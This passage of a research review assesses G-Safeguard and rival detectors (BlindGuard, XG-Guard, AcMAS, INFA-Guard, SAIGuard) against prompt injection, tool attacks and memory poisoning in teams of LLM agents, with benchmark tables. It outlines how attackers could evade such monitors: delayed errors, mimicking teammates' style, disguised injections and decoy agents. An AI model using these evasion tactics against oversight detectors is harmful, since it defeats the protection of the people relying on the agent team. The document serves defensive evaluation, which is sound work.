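The appendix also gives nearly identical figures for two models on MMLU in a chain. In rounds 1 to 3, the undefended team's figures are 33.57%, 40.07% and 43.69% with Llama, and 33.57%, 40.07% and 43.68% with DeepSeek-V3. Such a close match is very unlikely to be chance, so one row probably contains figures copied from the other. The error is more likely to be in the DeepSeek-V3 row, since its starting value of 16.36% is also far from the 4% to 9% in that model's other MMLU runs. Wang and colleagues use this row for the 33.23-point reduction that they quote in their introduction as the best chain result on MMLU.

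Random variation also makes the results harder to interpret, because the tables give one figure per combination and no margin of error. Llama teams in a star under the tool attack began at 49.14% in the undefended run and 38.79% in the defended one, a gap of more than 10 points before G-Safeguard could act. The undefended teams then rose by 21.55 points to 70.69%, while the defended teams rose by 10.35 points to 49.14%, so the defended teams worsened about half as much. Comparing only the final figures would suggest that the defence stopped all of the spread, because the defended teams ended at the same figure where the undefended teams began.

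### What the experiments did not measure

Wang and colleagues compared G-Safeguard only with no defence. They contrast it with Llama Guard in their discussion but did not run that filter or any other rival on the same attacks. They also did not test a version of their detector that reads each agent's text but ignores the links. The results therefore show that the whole method works in most of these settings, but not how much the graph contributes. Given the early drop in the DeepSeek-V3 example, the attackers' first answers alone may have been enough to identify many of them.

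The false-alarm rate is also missing, and ASR is a poor substitute for it. A crude defence that cut every link after the agents' first answers would probably keep ASR on CSQA near its starting average of 26.45%, because no agent would ever read an attacker's argument. That is slightly better than the 29.94% that G-Safeguard achieved, but the agents would no longer be working together. The improvement on GSM8K is some evidence that G-Safeguard leaves useful links in place, although agents might also improve by thinking again on their own. Wang and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would run the detector on teams without attackers, count the agents it flags and check whether isolating them makes the final answers worse.

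The attackers did not adapt to the detector. They followed fixed prompts, and most immediately began arguing for their answer or passing on their instruction. An adversary who knew about G-Safeguard could have an agent answer honestly at first and introduce the error later, or copy the tone of the normal agents. The experiments did not measure how well G-Safeguard would work against either tactic.

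## Which of its assumptions hold in later tests

Since 2025, several groups have tested G-Safeguard under conditions that Wang and colleagues did not try. Most were introducing a rival defence, so they chose the test conditions and had more reason to tune their own method than G-Safeguard. The exception is Hu and colleagues, who adapted existing attacks and defences to recommender systems and had no competing defence of their own.

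### Attacks the detector has not seen

A detector trained on labelled attacks works only as long as new attackers resemble the old ones. Miao and colleagues tested how far this holds when they introduced BlindGuard, which needs no labelled attacks. BlindGuard takes the embeddings of agents in normal conversations, adds random noise to some of them to imitate attackers, and trains a network to place the unaltered agents close together and the altered ones far away. In use, it gives agent *i* the score

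$$s(v_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $z_i$ is the network's list of numbers for agent *i*, and sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. An agent that differs from its teammates gets a high score, whatever the attack.

Miao and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal agent. Guessing gives 50%. On attack types it was trained on, G-Safeguard's AUC was between 93.8% and 100%, higher than BlindGuard's in all 24 combinations of attack and topology. But when they trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks, its AUC fell to between 59.6% and 64.0%, while BlindGuard's was between 73.3% and 78.7%.

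Even an untrained method did better than G-Safeguard on the same kind of memory attack. Miao and colleagues applied BlindGuard's formula directly to the Sentence-BERT embeddings and got 71.4% to 74.7%. G-Safeguard's training on prompt injection was therefore less useful here than a simple check for outliers.

The test also made detection easier by fixing the number of attackers, which an operator would not know. Each team contained exactly three, and each detector flagged the three agents with the highest scores. Nearly all the published AUC values are consistent with having been computed from those flags in 60 teams of eight. If they were, G-Safeguard found only 49% to 55% of the memory attackers, where random flags would find 37.5%, and each attacker it missed meant that an innocent agent lost its links. In a further test with three attackers but only two flags, apparently on MMLU questions,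 G-Safeguard's final ASR was 22% to 27%, compared with 17% to 19% with three flags.

G-Safeguard still helped when it was trained on a different attack from the one it faced. Under the memory attack, the final ASR averaged over the four topologies was about 25% without a defence, 15% with G-Safeguard trained on a different attack, 9% with BlindGuard, and 5% with G-Safeguard trained on the memory attack itself. G-Safeguard also helped in the chain, star and random graph when one attacked agent acted as a decoy, writing something irrelevant to distract the detector from the others. Its final ASR in those topologies was within three points of BlindGuard's and at least 11 points below that of undefended teams. An operator could also train G-Safeguard on several kinds of attack at once, but Miao and colleagues did not test this.

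*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) weakened the case for labels with XG-Guard, a detector trained only on normal conversations. XG-Guard reads single words and word fragments as well as whole replies, because a hostile instruction may take up only a few words of a harmless-looking message. Its AUC ranged from 87.1% to 99.6%, compared with 95.1% to 100% for G-Safeguard with labels. Rui Miao, Yixin Liu and Shirui Pan worked on both XG-Guard and BlindGuard, so the two studies are not independent.

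### Disguised attacks and agents that keep their own time

G-Safeguard reads what agents write and arranges it in rounds. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) object that an attacker can write in the same style as the other agents, and that many real systems have no common rounds because each agent acts as soon as its own task is ready. Their defence, AcMAS, instead reads activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text.

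AcMAS first averages the activations from normal runs into a prototype, $\mu$. It then takes the activation $h_i$ from the model's last layer at the end of agent *i*'s reply and measures how far it points away from the prototype:

$$\delta_i = 1 - \left\langle \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|},\, \mu \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, so $\delta_i$ is near zero for an agent processing its task normally. AcMAS flags the agent if $\delta_i$ exceeds 0.12. The calculation doesn't use the links between agents or the timing of their messages.

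Xu and colleagues compared the detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged agents that are attackers) with recall $R$ (the share of attackers that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the range over five sets of test material. The false positive rate is the share of normal agents that the detector flags.

| Detector | F1, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | False positive rate, synchronous | False positive rate, asynchronous |
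|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.45–0.50 |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 | 0.30–0.35 | 0.52–0.56 |
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.05–0.07 |

The abstract's figure of 0.38 for graph-based methods in asynchronous systems is the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. G-Safeguard alone averages 0.43, which is still bad because a defence that flags nearly half of the normal agents would wreck most teams. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained G-Safeguard on asynchronous conversations. If they didn't, the test shows that a detector trained on conversations with rounds fails when there are none, and one trained on irregular timing might do better.

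The evidence on disguised attacks is weaker. Xu and colleagues wrote prompt injections that copy the format and style of ordinary text. In one example, the question is whether hertz measure pitch, and the planted passages make the reasonable point that pitch depends on more than frequency. G-Safeguard's F1 in synchronous teams was 0.74 and 0.71 on the two sets of disguised prompts, no lower than its 0.69 to 0.72 on the tool and memory attacks, so the disguise doesn't explain the gap between G-Safeguard and AcMAS. G-Safeguard's AUC in synchronous teams was between 90.6% and 94.3%, which means it ranked most attackers above most normal agents. The threshold, which Wang and colleagues never specified, may be part of the problem.

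In a pilot study in *SAIGuard*, a tool attack on one of six agents shifted no single agent's state by more than 3.00% but shifted the team's combined state by 51.78%. This is one small experiment, but if the pattern is common, a detector that classifies agents one at a time could miss an attack that is obvious from the team's combined state.

AcMAS needs access to a model's activations, so an operator cannot use it on agents that run on a closed commercial model, whereas G-Safeguard needs only the messages. AcMAS also depends on past data. When Xu and colleagues built the prototype from 100 normal CSQA runs and moved to the tool-use tasks, AcMAS flagged every normal agent. Adding 100 normal runs from the new tasks made no difference, and F1 reached 0.86 only after 200. Xu and colleagues suggest discarding the old prototype when the task changes and computing a new one from 50 to 100 runs.

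### Leaving infected agents connected

G-Safeguard's training labels mark only the original attackers, and infected agents that it does not flag keep their links to other agents. Zhou and colleagues built INFA-Guard to handle both groups. Its detector estimates each agent's probability of being attacked and its probability of being infected. Because infections spread from other agents, training penalizes the detector for labelling an agent infected when none of its neighbours looks suspicious. INFA-Guard then replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, and has GPT-4o rewrite the replies of infected agents.

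The table gives the final ASR in percent for teams connected at random.

| Agents' model | Defence | CSQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 59.3 | 41.0 | 18.0 | 67.5 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | G-Safeguard | 31.7 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | INFA-Guard | 23.3 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 79.3 | 58.3 | 11.0 | 14.3 | 44.0 |
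| Qwen3-235B | G-Safeguard | 26.3 | 22.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | INFA-Guard | 13.4 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

INFA-Guard did better except on GSM8K, where the two tied. The results after each exchange suggest that untreated infection is only part of the reason. In the GPT-4o-mini teams under the tool attack, ASR with G-Safeguard rose from 9.3% after the first exchange to 13.1% after the third, while with INFA-Guard it fell from 6.2% to 2.1%. We would expect this if infected agents kept spreading the instruction in the G-Safeguard teams. On CSQA, however, ASR with G-Safeguard was 31.7% after both the first and third exchanges. The error had stopped spreading, and INFA-Guard already had most of its lead after the first exchange.

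Some of that lead may come from GPT-4o, which rewrites infected agents' replies using a prompt that includes the instruction "Give the correct answer". GPT-4o is a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini agents it corrects. Zhou and colleagues removed the parts of INFA-Guard one at a time. Removing the repair step weakened the defence the most, more than removing the detection of infected agents, and raised ASR to 12.9%. How a defence treats the agents it flags may therefore matter more than whether it has a separate category for infected ones.

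G-Safeguard compares well with five more defences that Zhou and colleagues tested in the same study. These include AgentSafe, which controls what each agent may see, and Inspector, in which an extra agent reviews and corrects messages. Across the two models and five kinds of test, G-Safeguard had a lower ASR in 44 of 50 comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini, only Inspector on CSQA and AgentSafe under the tool attack did better. The other four losses came from the tool attack on Qwen3-235B, where AgentSafe reduced ASR to 0.3% and also beat INFA-Guard. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard had the advantage of learning from labelled attacks, while the other five defences rely mainly on prompts and extra model calls.

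### What isolation costs

Wang and colleagues did not test G-Safeguard on teams without attackers. Miao and colleagues later did, and accuracy barely changed. On the questions from their prompt injection experiments, GPT-4o-mini teams answered 90.0% correctly without a defence and between 88.3% and 91.7% with G-Safeguard, depending on the topology. On the memory attack questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 98.3% in one topology and stayed the same in the others. These percentages are consistent with a set of 60 questions, which would make the largest loss one answer.

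Xu and colleagues found a much higher cost in teams under attack. They measured the share of correct answers on CSQA and GSM8K, and on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents:

| Condition | CSQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | HotPotQA, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.1 |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 78.9 | 63.9 | 35.5 |
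| Attack, AcMAS | 98.6 | 81.3 | 61.9 |

G-Safeguard recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost on CSQA and GSM8K, but only a little over half on HotPotQA. Missed attackers account for some of the remaining loss, so these figures alone do not show how much accuracy is lost by isolating agents.

In another experiment, on HotPotQA, Xu and colleagues kept the AcMAS detector but had it isolate the agents it flagged instead of correcting them. The share of tasks on which the team of agents produced any final answer fell from 98% to 68%, the same as G-Safeguard's. Detection was just as accurate, with an F1 of 0.95, so the loss came from isolating agents rather than from flagging the wrong ones.

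The two studies disagree because their teams of agents divided the work differently, and isolating an agent does more harm when no other agent does the same job. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, every agent answered the same question, so the others could make up for a silenced one. The team in the HotPotQA tests had five specialists, which picked out the names in the question, retrieved documents, selected evidence, reasoned from it and wrote the answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a question about the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. An attacker has tampered with the memory of the agent that looks up biographies, adding the false claim that Tolkien was born in England. Isolating that agent stops the false claim from spreading but leaves the next agent without a birthplace to work with.

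AcMAS keeps the agent and changes its activation:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \lambda_i(\mu - h_i)$$

The strength $\lambda_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and increases with the agent's distance from the prototype. The model then regenerates its reply from the altered activation, and in the example the agent correctly gives Tolkien's birthplace as Bloemfontein. The prototype is an average over other tasks and contains no facts about Tolkien, so the correct answer presumably comes from the model's training. The correction may work less well when the poisoned memory concerns information missing from the training data, such as a company's private records.

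*SAIGuard* takes a third approach and acts on messages before they arrive. It simulates each message's effect on the team and intervenes if the result looks abnormal. It blocks hostile messages from outside, but if someone has altered a message between two honest agents, it asks the sender to write the message again, whereas G-Safeguard could only cut off the sender.

### Moving to a recommender system

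Hu and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and Amazon, rebuilt G-Safeguard for a film recommender called AgentCF. Each viewer agent chooses among films and updates its memory of what it likes, and the film agents update their descriptions in response. The researchers tested teams of 100 viewer agents and between 50 and 200 film agents, and most of these teams were far larger than those in the other tests. They made a quarter of each group attackers and gave them odd ideas to spread, such as an enthusiasm for an obscure theatrical genre. An attack succeeded if the idea appeared in the memory of an agent that was not an attacker.

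Hu and colleagues varied how connected the agents were by changing the number of films a viewer agent considers at a time (one, two or three) and the number of viewers per film (0.5, 1 or 2). G-Safeguard reduced the contamination of viewer agents in every configuration. It made almost no difference for film agents when viewers considered only one film at a time or when there were 0.5 viewers per film. In better-connected systems, it helped film agents more once the attack had levelled off. Hu and colleagues don't explain the failures, but the failures are consistent with the detector's design. It relies partly on the messages an agent receives, so it has little information about a film agent that few viewers contact.

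BlindGuard did worse than G-Safeguard in the same system. It protected viewer agents moderately and gave film agents little benefit except in the configuration with the most viewers per film. Hu and colleagues suggest that film agents differ too much in how many viewers they meet for BlindGuard to learn what is normal. The ranking was the opposite in the memory attack test, where BlindGuard coped better with the unfamiliar attack. One difference between the tests is that Hu and colleagues gave G-Safeguard new labelled data from the recommender.

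This is the best evidence that the method can work outside question answering. However, Hu and colleagues used only one set of film ratings, did not test statistical significance over repeated runs, and did not measure whether the defence made the recommendations worse.

They also found that systems built on newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, were harder to attack, but they made that comparison without G-Safeguard. The newest agent models in the G-Safeguard tests by Miao, Xu, Zhou, Hu and their colleagues date from 2025. Those tests therefore don't show how much a separate detector would add for 2026 models, which may be better both at resisting misleading teammates and at misleading others.
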